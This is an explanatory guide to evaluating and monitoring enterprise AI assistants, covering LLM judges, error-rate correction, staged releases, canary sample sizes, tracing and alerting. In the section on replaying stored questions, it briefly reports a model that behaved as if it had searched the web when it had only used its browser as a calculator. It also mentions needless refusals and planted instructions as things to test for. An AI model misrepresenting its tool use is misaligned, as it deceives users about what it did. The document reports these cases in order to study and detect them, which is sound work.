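A model judge can grade free text against any written criterion, and it costs so little that reliability matters much more than price. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three lower-priced language models each graded about 5,000 items, for roughly $2, $4 and $20. Jev, a specialised classifier that returns probabilities instead of text, did the same work for 6 cents and was significantly less accurate in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

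Model judges can react to features unrelated to quality. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked models to pick the better of two answers, then asked again with the answers in reverse order. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Harmless padding swayed the MiniMax judges in about 13% of cases and the weakest judge in 55%. Grading one answer at a time avoids the order problem, but a judge may still reward length.

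Models tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding a second judge. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. "Wrong" here means different from the human label, and Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. Repeated votes by one model also add little. In *SLR-Eval*, a majority of nine model verdicts agreed with each human reviewer only about one percentage point more often than a single verdict did.

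### A judge for support cases

A general-purpose judge may also check the wrong things. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026) of Dell describe this problem in technical support. In production, they had seen answers pass standard measures even when they misread an error code or version number, put troubleshooting steps in the wrong order, ignored the escalation procedure, or lost track of the problem during a conversation.

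In one example, the search finds an article saying that software version 2.14 must be in place before a firmware patch. The assistant recommends applying the patch without checking the version. The search returned a relevant article and the patch is the right one, but the advice does not follow the required order.

The judge, GPT-4, receives the case's subject and description, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages and the answer. Its instructions forbid using outside knowledge. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 on eight dimensions and gives a short reason for each score. The table shows each dimension's weight and two models' average scores on the longer questions.

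| Dimension | What the judge checks | Weight | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Do the passages and case details support the claims? | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Retrieval correctness | Do the passages fit this case? | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Context sufficiency | Do they contain enough for a safe answer? | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Helpfulness | Does the answer move the case forward? | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
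| Answer type | Does it diagnose, instruct or ask as needed? | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Identifiers | Are error codes, versions and commands intact? | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Issue identification | Does it address the right problem? | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Resolution | Does it respect the required steps and earlier attempts? | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Weighted total | | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The data came from six months of real support logs, with personal details removed. It included 237 short questions, averaging 3.5 words, and 232 longer ones, averaging 15. Both models used the same search system. On the longer questions, gpt-oss scored about 0.10 higher overall, a gap too large to attribute to chance (*p* = 0.001). On the short ones, it led by only 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. Chhabra and colleagues estimate that grading costs about 1.4 cents per answer, or $6.60 for all 469.

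The standard measures gave mixed results. On the longer questions, Llama scored higher on "faithfulness", a form of groundedness (0.81 to 0.60), while gpt-oss scored higher on relevance (0.83 to 0.73).

But the new judge's grounding score put gpt-oss ahead on the same questions, reversing the faithfulness ranking. The two scores measure nearly the same property, so at least one is misleading. To check the new judge, two experts gave yes-or-no verdicts on grounding, identifiers and resolution for 60 answers. The judge agreed with them 88% of the time on grounding, 91% on identifiers and 84% on resolution. With only 60 answers, the true agreement on resolution could be from about 73% to 91%. The experts did not check the faithfulness score, so it is still unclear which score is misleading.

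Chhabra and colleagues also repeated the evaluation with Llama as the judge, and gpt-oss again scored higher than Llama on both short and long questions. This is reassuring because GPT-4, the original judge, and gpt-oss both come from OpenAI, and a judge might favour models from its own family.

The weighted total is a risky test for release. An answer that corrupts a command loses at most 0.10 directly, so it could still score 0.90, which means no meaningful issues on the study's scale. Some other scores would probably fall too, but a company should still set a minimum score for each dimension.

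### Checking a judge against human labels

Simple agreement is a poor test of a judge when errors are rare. If 4% of answers are wrong, a judge that passes everything is right 96% of the time and finds no errors. The 91% agreement on identifiers at Dell may have this problem, since both models usually got them right.

Two separate numbers are more useful: sensitivity, the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, and specificity, the share of right answers that it passes. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 is right about 94% of the time, which is less often than the useless judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends choosing judges by the average of sensitivity and specificity. On that measure, this judge scores 87.5% and the useless one 50%.

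To estimate these numbers, experts grade a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. The company can then correct the judge's overall result. The judge flags some answers that are wrong and some that are right, so:

flagged rate = true error rate × sensitivity + (1 − true error rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging gives:

**true error rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

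In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Suppose the judge above flags 8% of answers. The estimated error rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. At that rate, 40 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge flags 32 of them and misses 8. It also flags 48 of the 960 right answers, so 48 of its 80 flags, or 60%, are false alarms, and the flagged rate is twice the true error rate. If more than 20% of answers were wrong, the flagged rate would be lower than the true error rate, because the judge would miss more wrong answers than it flagged right ones.

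Anthropic advises developers to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few carefully hand-graded ones. More questions reduce chance variation but cannot remove this bias, so the judge will still flag about 8% of answers however many it grades.

The correction is very sensitive to the specificity figure. The estimated error rate would be 1.4% if the true specificity were 0.93, and 6.5% if it were 0.97. An expert sample with 100 right answers is too small to distinguish these cases. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the sample, the 95% margin around the 4% estimate is about 5.5 percentage points either way, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of answers. With 1,000 right answers, the margin falls to about 1.8 points. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling more right answers than wrong ones when the judge passes most answers.

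If experts instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 2.7 points. So for this judge and error rate, human grading alone gives a better estimate from the same 200 labels. Lee and colleagues also tested seven model judges on predicting which chatbot answers people preferred. None beat human-only grading with the same number of labels, though GPT-4.1-mini did on another test set.

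A judge like this is more useful for finding errors than for counting them. Of the answers it flags, 40% are wrong, compared with 4% of all answers, so an expert who reads only flagged answers finds errors ten times as fast as one who reads answers at random. But that expert won't see the 8 wrong answers the judge missed. Reading a sample of the answers it passed may reveal some of them.

### When the correction fails

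The formula works only if the judge is as accurate on the answers it is grading as it was on the expert sample. Suppose its specificity is 0.98 on leave questions and 0.80 on IT troubleshooting. If five-sixths of the right answers in the expert sample are about leave, the overall specificity is 0.95. If the next test set is split evenly between the two subjects and the true error rate is still 4%, the judge flags about 14% of answers and the formula gives an error rate of about 12%. The remedy is to estimate the error rate separately for each kind of question, then weight the results by how common each kind is.

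Researchers often cannot confirm that a model judge's error rates carry over from the sample where they were measured. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On a sample labelled by experts, the model had a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97, and the researchers used these figures to correct results from 65,704 pairs. The sample contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, and the paper calls the assumption that the error rates carry over to such pairs plausible but untested.

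Replacing the judge also makes the old figures invalid, but the company can get new ones without more human work by running the new judge on the answers its experts have already labelled. A new version of the assistant is harder to deal with, because the judge may be better at spotting errors in one version's answers than in the other's.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case in which a model judge's verdicts reversed the ranking of two models. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared set of human labels increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval, 19 to 49 points).

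The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction formula divides by this value, so a small value magnifies any mismatch between the labelled sample and the answers being graded.

Fiedler got better results from PPI++, a method that needs human labels for each model. It takes the accuracy that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the answers and its pass rate on the sample. It gives this adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. On biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. On maths, where the judge was more accurate, it came within about one point of the true gap.

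A company that compares two versions of its assistant should therefore have experts label answers from both. A new prompt that makes replies longer and more confident could make errors harder for the model judge to spot, so the new version would look better without being more accurate. If the judge's accuracy clearly differs between the versions, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the most favorable estimate.

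## Releasing a change in stages

An enterprise assistant keeps changing after its first release. Its developers rewrite a prompt, rebuild the search index, tighten a permission rule or replace the language model, and they can't always choose when. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes a method for moving business products between models, reports forced model replacements about every 12 months.

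A new model can affect more than the final answer. One question may pass through a safety check, a step that rewrites the query and a step that writes the answer, each with its own prompt that needs retesting (*AI Assurance*, 2026). Many developers seem to skip this retesting. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications as they moved off retired models and found that only 4.5% of the descriptions of these changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Some developers may have tested without saying so, and companies may be more careful than open-source projects.

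A careful team releases a change in stages, so that it finds most faults before many employees meet them.

| Stage | What it can detect | What it exposes users to |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored questions | Worse answers, missed passages, needless refusals | No new answers, but testers may see personal data |
| Shadow running | Slow replies and faults with current documents and permissions | No new answers, but logs may hold restricted passages |
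| Canary release | Large failures in use, complaints, rephrased questions | New errors, for a small share of users |
| A/B comparison | A measurable difference from the old version | New errors, for everyone in the test group |
| Full release | Rare errors that smaller groups never met | New errors, for everyone |

An A/B comparison randomly assigns users to two versions and compares the results. A canary release that picks its users at random is an A/B comparison with groups of very unequal size.

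### A prompt that helped one task and hurt another

Even a change that looks like an obvious improvement needs testing. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) compared plain prompts with versions that added general-purpose advice. The original run, from January 2026, used Llama 3 8B, a small model, on 50 hand-written cases. The added advice raised the score for following instructions from 8 to 10 out of 15. But it lowered the score for answering from a supplied document from 14 to 12 out of 15, and it lowered the score for extracting data, such as invoice totals, from 20 to 18 out of 20. Differences of two cases could easily be due to chance.

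Commey later expanded the experiment to 30 cases per task, five prompts and a second small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check.

| Model and task | Baseline | Short wrapper | Generic rules | Full improved prompt | Advice that respects the task's format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama, documents | 19 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
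| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, documents | 26 | 24 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The generic rules cut Qwen's document score from 26 to 9, a drop too large to attribute to chance. The same rules slightly raised Llama's score. With the full improved prompt, Qwen got a perfect extraction score but answered ten fewer document questions correctly, so a team that tested only extraction would have released the prompt.

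For Llama, the effect on extraction reversed between the two runs. In the larger run, a reply passed only if all of it was valid JSON, a strict data format. With the baseline prompt, Llama often put explanations or formatting marks around the data, so those replies failed. The first run probably accepted such replies. A team therefore has to set its pass criteria before comparing prompts.

The document test is also a rough measure. It checked for citation marks and expected words, so some of Qwen's failures may have been correct answers without a citation. Both models are small and old, so the size of these effects is weak evidence of how large they would be in current models.

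### Replaying stored questions

In a replay, the team runs the new version on questions that employees have already asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how well this predicts live behaviour at OpenAI. They cut ChatGPT conversations off after a user message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A model grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, they repeated the count on live traffic.

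When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. OpenAI had a test set of prompts that had previously caused trouble, but it covered only disallowed content, such as sexual material. On those categories, replay was right 92% of the time and the test set 54%. Replay was much less reliable when rates changed little. Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

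Replay also underestimated one rate by a factor of 21. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the replay setup and the live one. They could tell because replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 should have reproduced the live rate and didn't. Any company can run the same check by replaying its current version first. If the results don't match that version's traces, the replay setup needs fixing before its predictions can be trusted.

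The study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise conversations and file attachments. For an enterprise assistant, the documents and permissions behind a question from March may have changed by June, so the team should run both versions on the same current copy of the documents instead of comparing new answers with stored ones. An assistant that can take actions also needs simulated or read-only tools during the test, since an untested version could otherwise send a real email.

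Comparing only the average score would hide many of the changes. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) examined nine pairings of a commercial model upgrade with a test set. In all nine, some items got reliably better and others got reliably worse. Even where the overall score rose, up to 8.3% of items got reliably worse. The paper also cites measurements on open-weight models in which asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes.

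Reading the changed items often shows the cause. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes moving a customer-service assistant at the bank Nubank from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. GPT-4.1 looked up the customer's data before replying even when the prompt didn't ask it to, but GPT-5 did so only when explicitly instructed. Adding one line to the prompt fixed the problem.

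### Running the new version unseen

Replay uses old questions, so it misses whatever employees have started asking since. In shadow running, the software sends a copy of each live question to the new version and stores its reply, while the employee sees only the old version's answer. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proposes this step between offline tests and the canary because live requests arrive in volumes and lengths that a fixed test set doesn't reproduce.

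Shadow running is especially useful for testing a new permission rule. The team can list the passages that each version retrieves for the same employee and review any that only the new version returned. If the new rule would show HR case files to a payroll clerk, the team can catch the problem before the clerk sees them. The shadow logs will also contain passages from those files, so they need access limits at least as strict as those on the files themselves.

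*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running for high-risk uses. For features that directly influence what users do, it recommends limited releases with stopping criteria set in advance. The main drawback of shadow running for a chat assistant is that employees see and respond to only the old version's replies, so the team can judge single replies from the new version but not a whole conversation with it. Answering every question twice also roughly doubles the computing cost.

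### Giving it to a small group

A canary release gives the new version to a small share of users and leaves everyone else on the old one. Nubank launched each variant of its card-delivery assistant to 1% of traffic and then increased the share, using offline scores to discard weak variants. Gupta and colleagues recommend watching a new version's customer ratings, errors, transfers to human staff and the share of problems it solves without staff.

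The comparison has to cover the same days for both versions. In a week when the company announces a new leave policy, employees ask harder questions, and a team that compared the canary with the previous week's results would blame the new version. Traffic can also shift during the comparison. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) therefore treats the length of the comparison and the margin that triggers a rollback as settings to test, not as "fixed operational folklore". It also makes sense to assign each user to one version, so that an employee isn't told in a single conversation that leave lasts 16 weeks and then that it lasts 20.

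*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating the decision. A new version must first beat the old one on a fixed test set by a statistically significant margin. It then receives about 10% of live traffic, and the software rolls it back if its scores fall. The design is sensible, but it is still a proposal from a vendor, FlowX.AI. The figures in its insurance example are illustrative, so they don't show how often automatic rollback would catch a bad release or reverse a good one. Requiring the new version to beat the old one is also too strict when a model has to be replaced, because the new version then only needs to be no worse.

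### How many answers a canary needs

Suppose the old version gets 2% of answers wrong and the new one 3%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% power) and uses a two-sided 5% test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the versions are equally good. The standard formula for comparing two proportions is:

answers per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

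With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.03, this gives 7.85 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 scored answers in each group. If employees ask 10,000 questions a day, a 10% canary receives 1,000 of them and takes about four days to reach that number, provided the team scores every answer. In that time, the canary group gets about 40 more wrong answers than it would have gotten from the old version.

Commey suggests a canary of 5–10% for 24 to 48 hours. A canary that short will find crashes and large failures, but with 2,000 scored answers per group after two days, it has only about a 53% chance of detecting a 50% increase in wrong answers. Checking for significance every day and stopping at the first positive result isn't a safe shortcut, because over four days it raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 13%.

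Scoring is often the main constraint. At three minutes per answer, experts would need 380 hours to grade both groups. A model judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would flag 6.5% of the old version's answers and 7.25% of the new one's. The judge's errors narrow the gap between versions to 0.75 percentage points, which takes about 18,000 answers per group to detect, or 18 days of canary traffic.

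Rarer harms take much longer to detect. Detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 answers per group, or more than three weeks, if every answer is scored correctly. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000, or nearly eight months. A four-day canary with no detected leaks is therefore almost no evidence that the new version leaks confidential files no more often than the old one. For harms this serious, the team shouldn't wait for statistical significance. One confirmed leak is reason enough to stop the canary and investigate.

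Small organisations have this problem even with common errors. *EvidenT* (2026) reports a one-month pilot of an employee assistant in which 55 users asked about 4,000 questions. A 10% canary there would receive about 400 questions a month and need more than nine months to detect the rise from 2% to 3%. Splitting the users evenly would cut this to about two months but expose half the staff to the new version.

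Such an organisation learns more by giving both versions the same questions, through replay or shadow running, because only the questions on which they differ then affect the comparison. Suppose the new version introduces errors on 1.5% of all questions and fixes errors on another 0.5%. The error rate again rises by one percentage point, but detecting the rise now takes about 1,600 questions, or roughly 12 days of the pilot's traffic. All of these figures assume independent questions, so 55 people who keep returning to the same topics would provide somewhat less information.

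### CARE: from simulation to live comparison

The most detailed published results from a staged release come from a system that serves customers, not employees. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service, developed a cheaper in-house model to replace GPT-5.4 in its customer-service assistant, which handles problems such as missing items and refunds in seven regions.

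Each new version first runs through 559 simulated cases. In one type of case, the order system lists a meal as delivered, but the customer says it never came. The assistant sees the delivery record only if it looks up the order, and the simulated customer learns of it only from the assistant or a status display. To pass, the assistant must take the required steps, avoid forbidden ones and leave the order in the right state. Telling the customer that a refund has gone through doesn't count unless the simulated system shows one.

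An outside language model then checks the same conversations for faults that the pass mark doesn't cover, such as poor wording, which gives a "Bad Case" rate. The combined score is the average of the simulation accuracy and 100 minus the Bad Case rate. A new version must score at least as high as the current one. If it does, it then serves part of the live traffic alongside GPT-5.4.

The main live measure is customer satisfaction, calculated as the share of ratings that are four or five stars. Transfers to human staff are a secondary signal, because handing over a difficult case can be the right decision. A person approves each release, and the previous version stays available as a fallback.

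| Version | Simulation accuracy | Bad Case rate | Combined score | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 points |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

V1 is the best argument for the live stage. Its combined score rose by more than a point, while its satisfaction gap widened from 4.6 to 8 points. There were few ratings in the early periods, so some of the widening may be due to chance, but the offline score did not indicate that the gap would widen.

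Jiang and colleagues describe the last two versions as level with GPT-5.4, since neither difference is statistically significant. Calculated from the reported *p*-value, the 95% confidence interval for V5 runs from about 3 points worse to 6 points better. The company also fixed the surrounding software between versions, so the trend can't be attributed entirely to the model. GPT-5.4 received the same fixes at the same time, so the comparison within each period is still fair.

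The release rule needs both offline scores, as one failed experiment shows. A differently trained version handed every conversation to a human in its first reply. Its Bad Case rate was 1.88%, lower than V5's, because it made few decisions it could get wrong, but it passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. Averaging the two scores can still hide a decline in one of them. For example, V5 had 12 fewer Bad Cases than V4 but failed six more simulations.

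Satisfaction is a less reliable measure of quality for an employee assistant than for a customer-service assistant, because an employee often can't tell that an answer is wrong, while a customer soon knows whether a refund arrived. A company copying this design should also have experts check a sample of live answers.

Other companies have found closer agreement between offline and live results. At Nubank, variants with fewer offline failures tended to get better customer ratings. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) checked an offline score against live experiments on a chat assistant at Meta. In 113 comparisons, the raw score pointed in the wrong direction 31 times. A version calibrated on earlier results never did, though it worked less well when the two models were of similar capability.

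Meta measured engagement rather than correctness, but its calibration method is still worth copying. A company that records the offline and live results of every release can learn how far to trust its offline score.

### Rolling back

If the new version does worse, the team returns everyone to the old one. This is easy for a prompt and harder for a search index. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) points out that a model may depend on a particular embedding index, so the team has to restore matching versions together. If the team restored the old embedding model but kept the new index, the question and the documents would have embeddings from different models, and the search results would be close to random. The team also has to keep the old index up to date during the canary, or a rollback could bring back the 2023 leave policy that HR had just removed.

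Rollback also requires the old version to still be available. A team can't return to a model that its provider has switched off, so it needs to finish its canary before the old model's retirement date. Reversing a faulty permission rule stops further exposure, but it can't undo what employees have already read.

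## Logs, user feedback and alerts in production

After a full release, the company can investigate only what its software has stored. Suppose the Dublin employee complains in December about an answer from August. By then HR has removed the 2023 leave policy, the developers have rewritten the prompt and the provider has updated the model. The investigator needs the trace of the original request, because asking the question again would show little about the August answer.

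### What a trace must hold

The table lists what an investigator needs to reconstruct a bad answer, with invented entries for the leave question.

| Field | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| User's role and location, as the system read them | Permanent staff, Munich | Whether the staff directory was out of date |
| Question and earlier messages | "How much parental leave do I get?" | Whether the employee left out a detail |
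| Retrieved passages and document versions | Leave policy, 2023 version | Whether the model misread the policy or received the wrong one |
| Permission decisions and reasons | HR case folder: allowed, shared with everyone | Whether the filter failed or the permissions were too wide |
| Model, prompt and index versions | Prompt 41, index of 3 August | Which release to suspect, and who else it affected |
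| Tool calls and their results | Leave-balance lookup: timed out | Whether the assistant did what its reply claims |
| Answer and citations | "16 weeks", with a link to the 2023 policy | What the employee read |
| Later user actions | Opened the link, filed no ticket | Whether the employee checked the answer |

Later user actions are the hardest to capture because many of them happen in other software. If an employee doubts the answer and emails HR, the assistant's log doesn't record it. HR can identify some of these cases by asking on its ticket form whether the employee tried the assistant first.

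The search, the permission filter and the model often run on different systems, each with its own log. All the logs have to include the same identifier for a given request, or nobody can match the passage the search returned with the answer the model wrote from it.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for the data logged by software from different makers. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one step such as a search or a call to a model, and the spans from one request make up a trace. Its conventions for generative AI have grown quickly. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.38 added details of tool calls and an event for evaluations, and version 1.40 added a span for retrieval.

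OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still unfinished. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they are labelled "Development" (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). They had no official release as of 21 August.

Names can therefore still change. Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so an alert that filters on the old name would miss requests from any component that uses the new one. The transition rule in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* keeps the old names as the default for older software, so two parts of one assistant can use different names at the same time. A company that builds its own assistant should probably adopt the conventions anyway, since outside tools won't recognize names it invents. But it should record which version each component uses and check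 its alerts after every update.

The conventions may also omit information an investigator needs. None of the additions that Greptime lists for versions 1.37 to 1.41 concerns permission decisions, so a company will probably have to define its own fields for those. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, points out that diagnosing a bad answer usually means reading the prompt and the reply, but standard conventions don't capture such sensitive text by default. A company that keeps the default could therefore lack the text of the 16-week answer even if it has complete timing data for it.

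### Ratings and other signals

Most chat assistants ask users to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but few users do. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe a Belgian hospital's assistant, which answers staff questions using patient records and reference documents. During a one-month pilot with 28 physicians, users rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Over the next five months, 1,028 people used it and rated less than 1% of its answers, giving 90 positive and 100 negative ratings.

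Griot and colleagues think the pilot's higher rate reflected keen volunteers who knew they were being studied. They also suggest that busy staff skip the extra clicks and that people rarely praise an answer that was merely good enough. In the pilot, 13 of the 18 ratings with a written comment were negative.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. One physician gave an answer a thumbs-up but commented that it had failed to transcribe a surgical protocol accurately. Another marked an answer as a hallucination because it said palliative care was under consideration, which the notes didn't mention, but added that the statement was true. A team will learn more from reading the comments on a few dozen ratings than from counting how many were positive or negative.

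Trends in feedback can also mislead. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) studied a tool from the software company Canvas Medical that writes clinical notes from recorded visits. Error reports fell from 79% of feedback in September to 30% in December. The team attributes the drop to its fixes, but the three months produced only 107 comments, and the share of error reports also falls when unhappy users stop writing. In the company's controlled tests, the median score stayed at about 84% after changes to prompts and data formats, then rose to 95% with newer models. A team that sees its feedback improve should therefore rerun a fixed test set before deciding which change helped.

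What users do after an answer covers far more of the traffic than ratings do, but each action has several possible explanations.

**Rephrased questions.** An employee who asks "How much parental leave do I get?" and then types "parental leave weeks Ireland 2026" was probably unhappy with the first answer, but may only have wanted more detail. Griot and colleagues suggest logging the time until the next question as a further clue.

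**Abandonment.** Someone who closes the chat after one answer may have given up or found what they needed. An employee who believes the wrong 16-week answer behaves the same way as one who received the right answer, so this signal doesn't detect the most convincing errors.

**Escalation to a person.** A rise in requests to HR can mean that the assistant's answers got worse, or that it has stopped guessing about adoption leave and now correctly sends people to HR.

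Automated checks can catch problems that users don't notice. Rules are cheap enough to run on every answer, and can check that the cited policy is the current version and that no retrieved passage comes from a folder of HR case files. Model judges cost more, so companies may run them on only a sample of traffic. A random sample includes answers given to the majority of users, who neither complain nor rephrase their questions.

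### From a signal to an alert

An alert compares a measure with a baseline, its normal level, and notifies someone when the difference passes a threshold. The baseline has to allow for regular cycles in usage. At the Belgian hospital, 88.7% of conversations took place on weekdays, so comparing a Sunday with the previous Friday would trigger false alerts.

Breaking the measure down by user group can matter more than the exact threshold. Suppose employees normally rephrase 8% of their questions, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. An alert set three standard deviations above this baseline goes off at 9.5%. A faulty index update then hides the contractors' leave policy, and contractors start rephrasing 20% of their questions. They ask only 4% of all questions, so the overall rate rises to about 8.5% and no alert goes off. If the company tracks contractors separately,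 with a standard deviation of 2 points because the group is smaller, their rate passes its threshold of 14% on the first day. A breakdown by version would likewise show whether a rise affects only users of the new release.

But every added measure also adds false alarms. A normally distributed measure falls more than three standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, on about 0.27% of days. If a company checks 20 independent measures every day for 30 days, the expected number of false alarms is:

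20 × 30 × 0.0027 ≈ 1.6

The chance of at least one false alarm in the month is 1 − 0.9973^600, or about 80%. Splitting each measure by two versions and five user groups gives 200 measures and about 16 false alarms a month. Measures are rarely independent; for example, rephrasing and escalation tend to rise together. The expected number of false alarms stays the same, but they will arrive in clusters, which makes them look more convincing.

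Raising the threshold to four standard deviations cuts the 16 false alarms to about 0.4 a month but slows detection. A fault that raises a measure by three standard deviations triggers an alert on half of all days at the lower threshold and on only about 16% at the higher one. A company can keep the lower threshold for a few important measures and review the rest on a schedule. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes this approach in an example plan for overseeing a clinical system, which combines weekly or monthly reviews with extra ones after incidents, sudden shifts and software updates.

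Some events should be investigated after a single occurrence. For example, if a rule flags a passage from an HR case file in a payroll clerk's trace, someone should look at that trace the same day.

When an alert goes off, the investigator has to determine whether the questions have changed or the answers have got worse. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for a separate statistical test of each. When a company announces a new leave policy, questions about leave may triple that week while the answers stay correct. If HR replaces a policy but the search index keeps the old version, the questions look normal but the answers are wrong. Only the quality test can detect the outdated index, and it is more expensive because someone has to check the answers.

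The share of answers that a model judge flags can also rise because the judge has changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that experts have labelled. If its verdicts on those cases shift, the judge has changed. The fixed set can't show whether the judge still works on current questions, so experts also need to review recent answers, including ones that the judge accepted.

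Someone also has to act on the alert. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring plans at Stanford Health Care that list what to measure, when to review it, who is responsible and what action to take. IHI, a health-care improvement organisation, reports that some hospitals share responsibility for each model among a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. For a leave assistant, the equivalents would be someone from HR, someone from the evaluation team and an engineer. It makes sense to draw on the expertise of all three, but one of them should own each alert. Otherwise, each may assume that another is handling it.

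### What NIST's report found

The NIST report AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues (March 2026), is the broadest public survey of these problems. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 US government staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants. They sorted the participants' remarks and excerpts from 87 papers into six categories of monitoring. The questions about leave in this table are illustrations.

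| Category | What a company might ask about a leave assistant |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still give the right number of weeks? |
| Operational | Does it respond promptly and stay available? |
| Human factors | Do employees understand the answers and check the sources? |
| Security | Can someone plant instructions in a document it reads? |
| Compliance | Does it follow data-protection and labour law? |
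| Large-scale impacts | Does it leave employees better or worse off overall? |

Operational and compliance monitoring received less attention than the other categories in both the workshops and the papers. Workshop participants devoted a larger share of their remarks to human factors, while the papers gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may be neglecting human factors. That is plausible, but the workshop figures count remarks, while the literature figures count papers with at least one relevant excerpt. A paper that discusses human factors at length still counts only once.

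Participants said it was difficult to collect logs from components that run on separate infrastructure. They also said that some employees take their questions to AI services on personal accounts and devices, which leaves the company with no record of those questions, a problem that better logging can't solve.

Participants were still asking how to tell when a model has become stale because of drift, a change over time in questions, documents or model behaviour. They also wanted agreed baselines and thresholds for triggering a review, and they lacked reliable reference answers to compare with live ones. In healthcare, Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found plans for monitoring after release in only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

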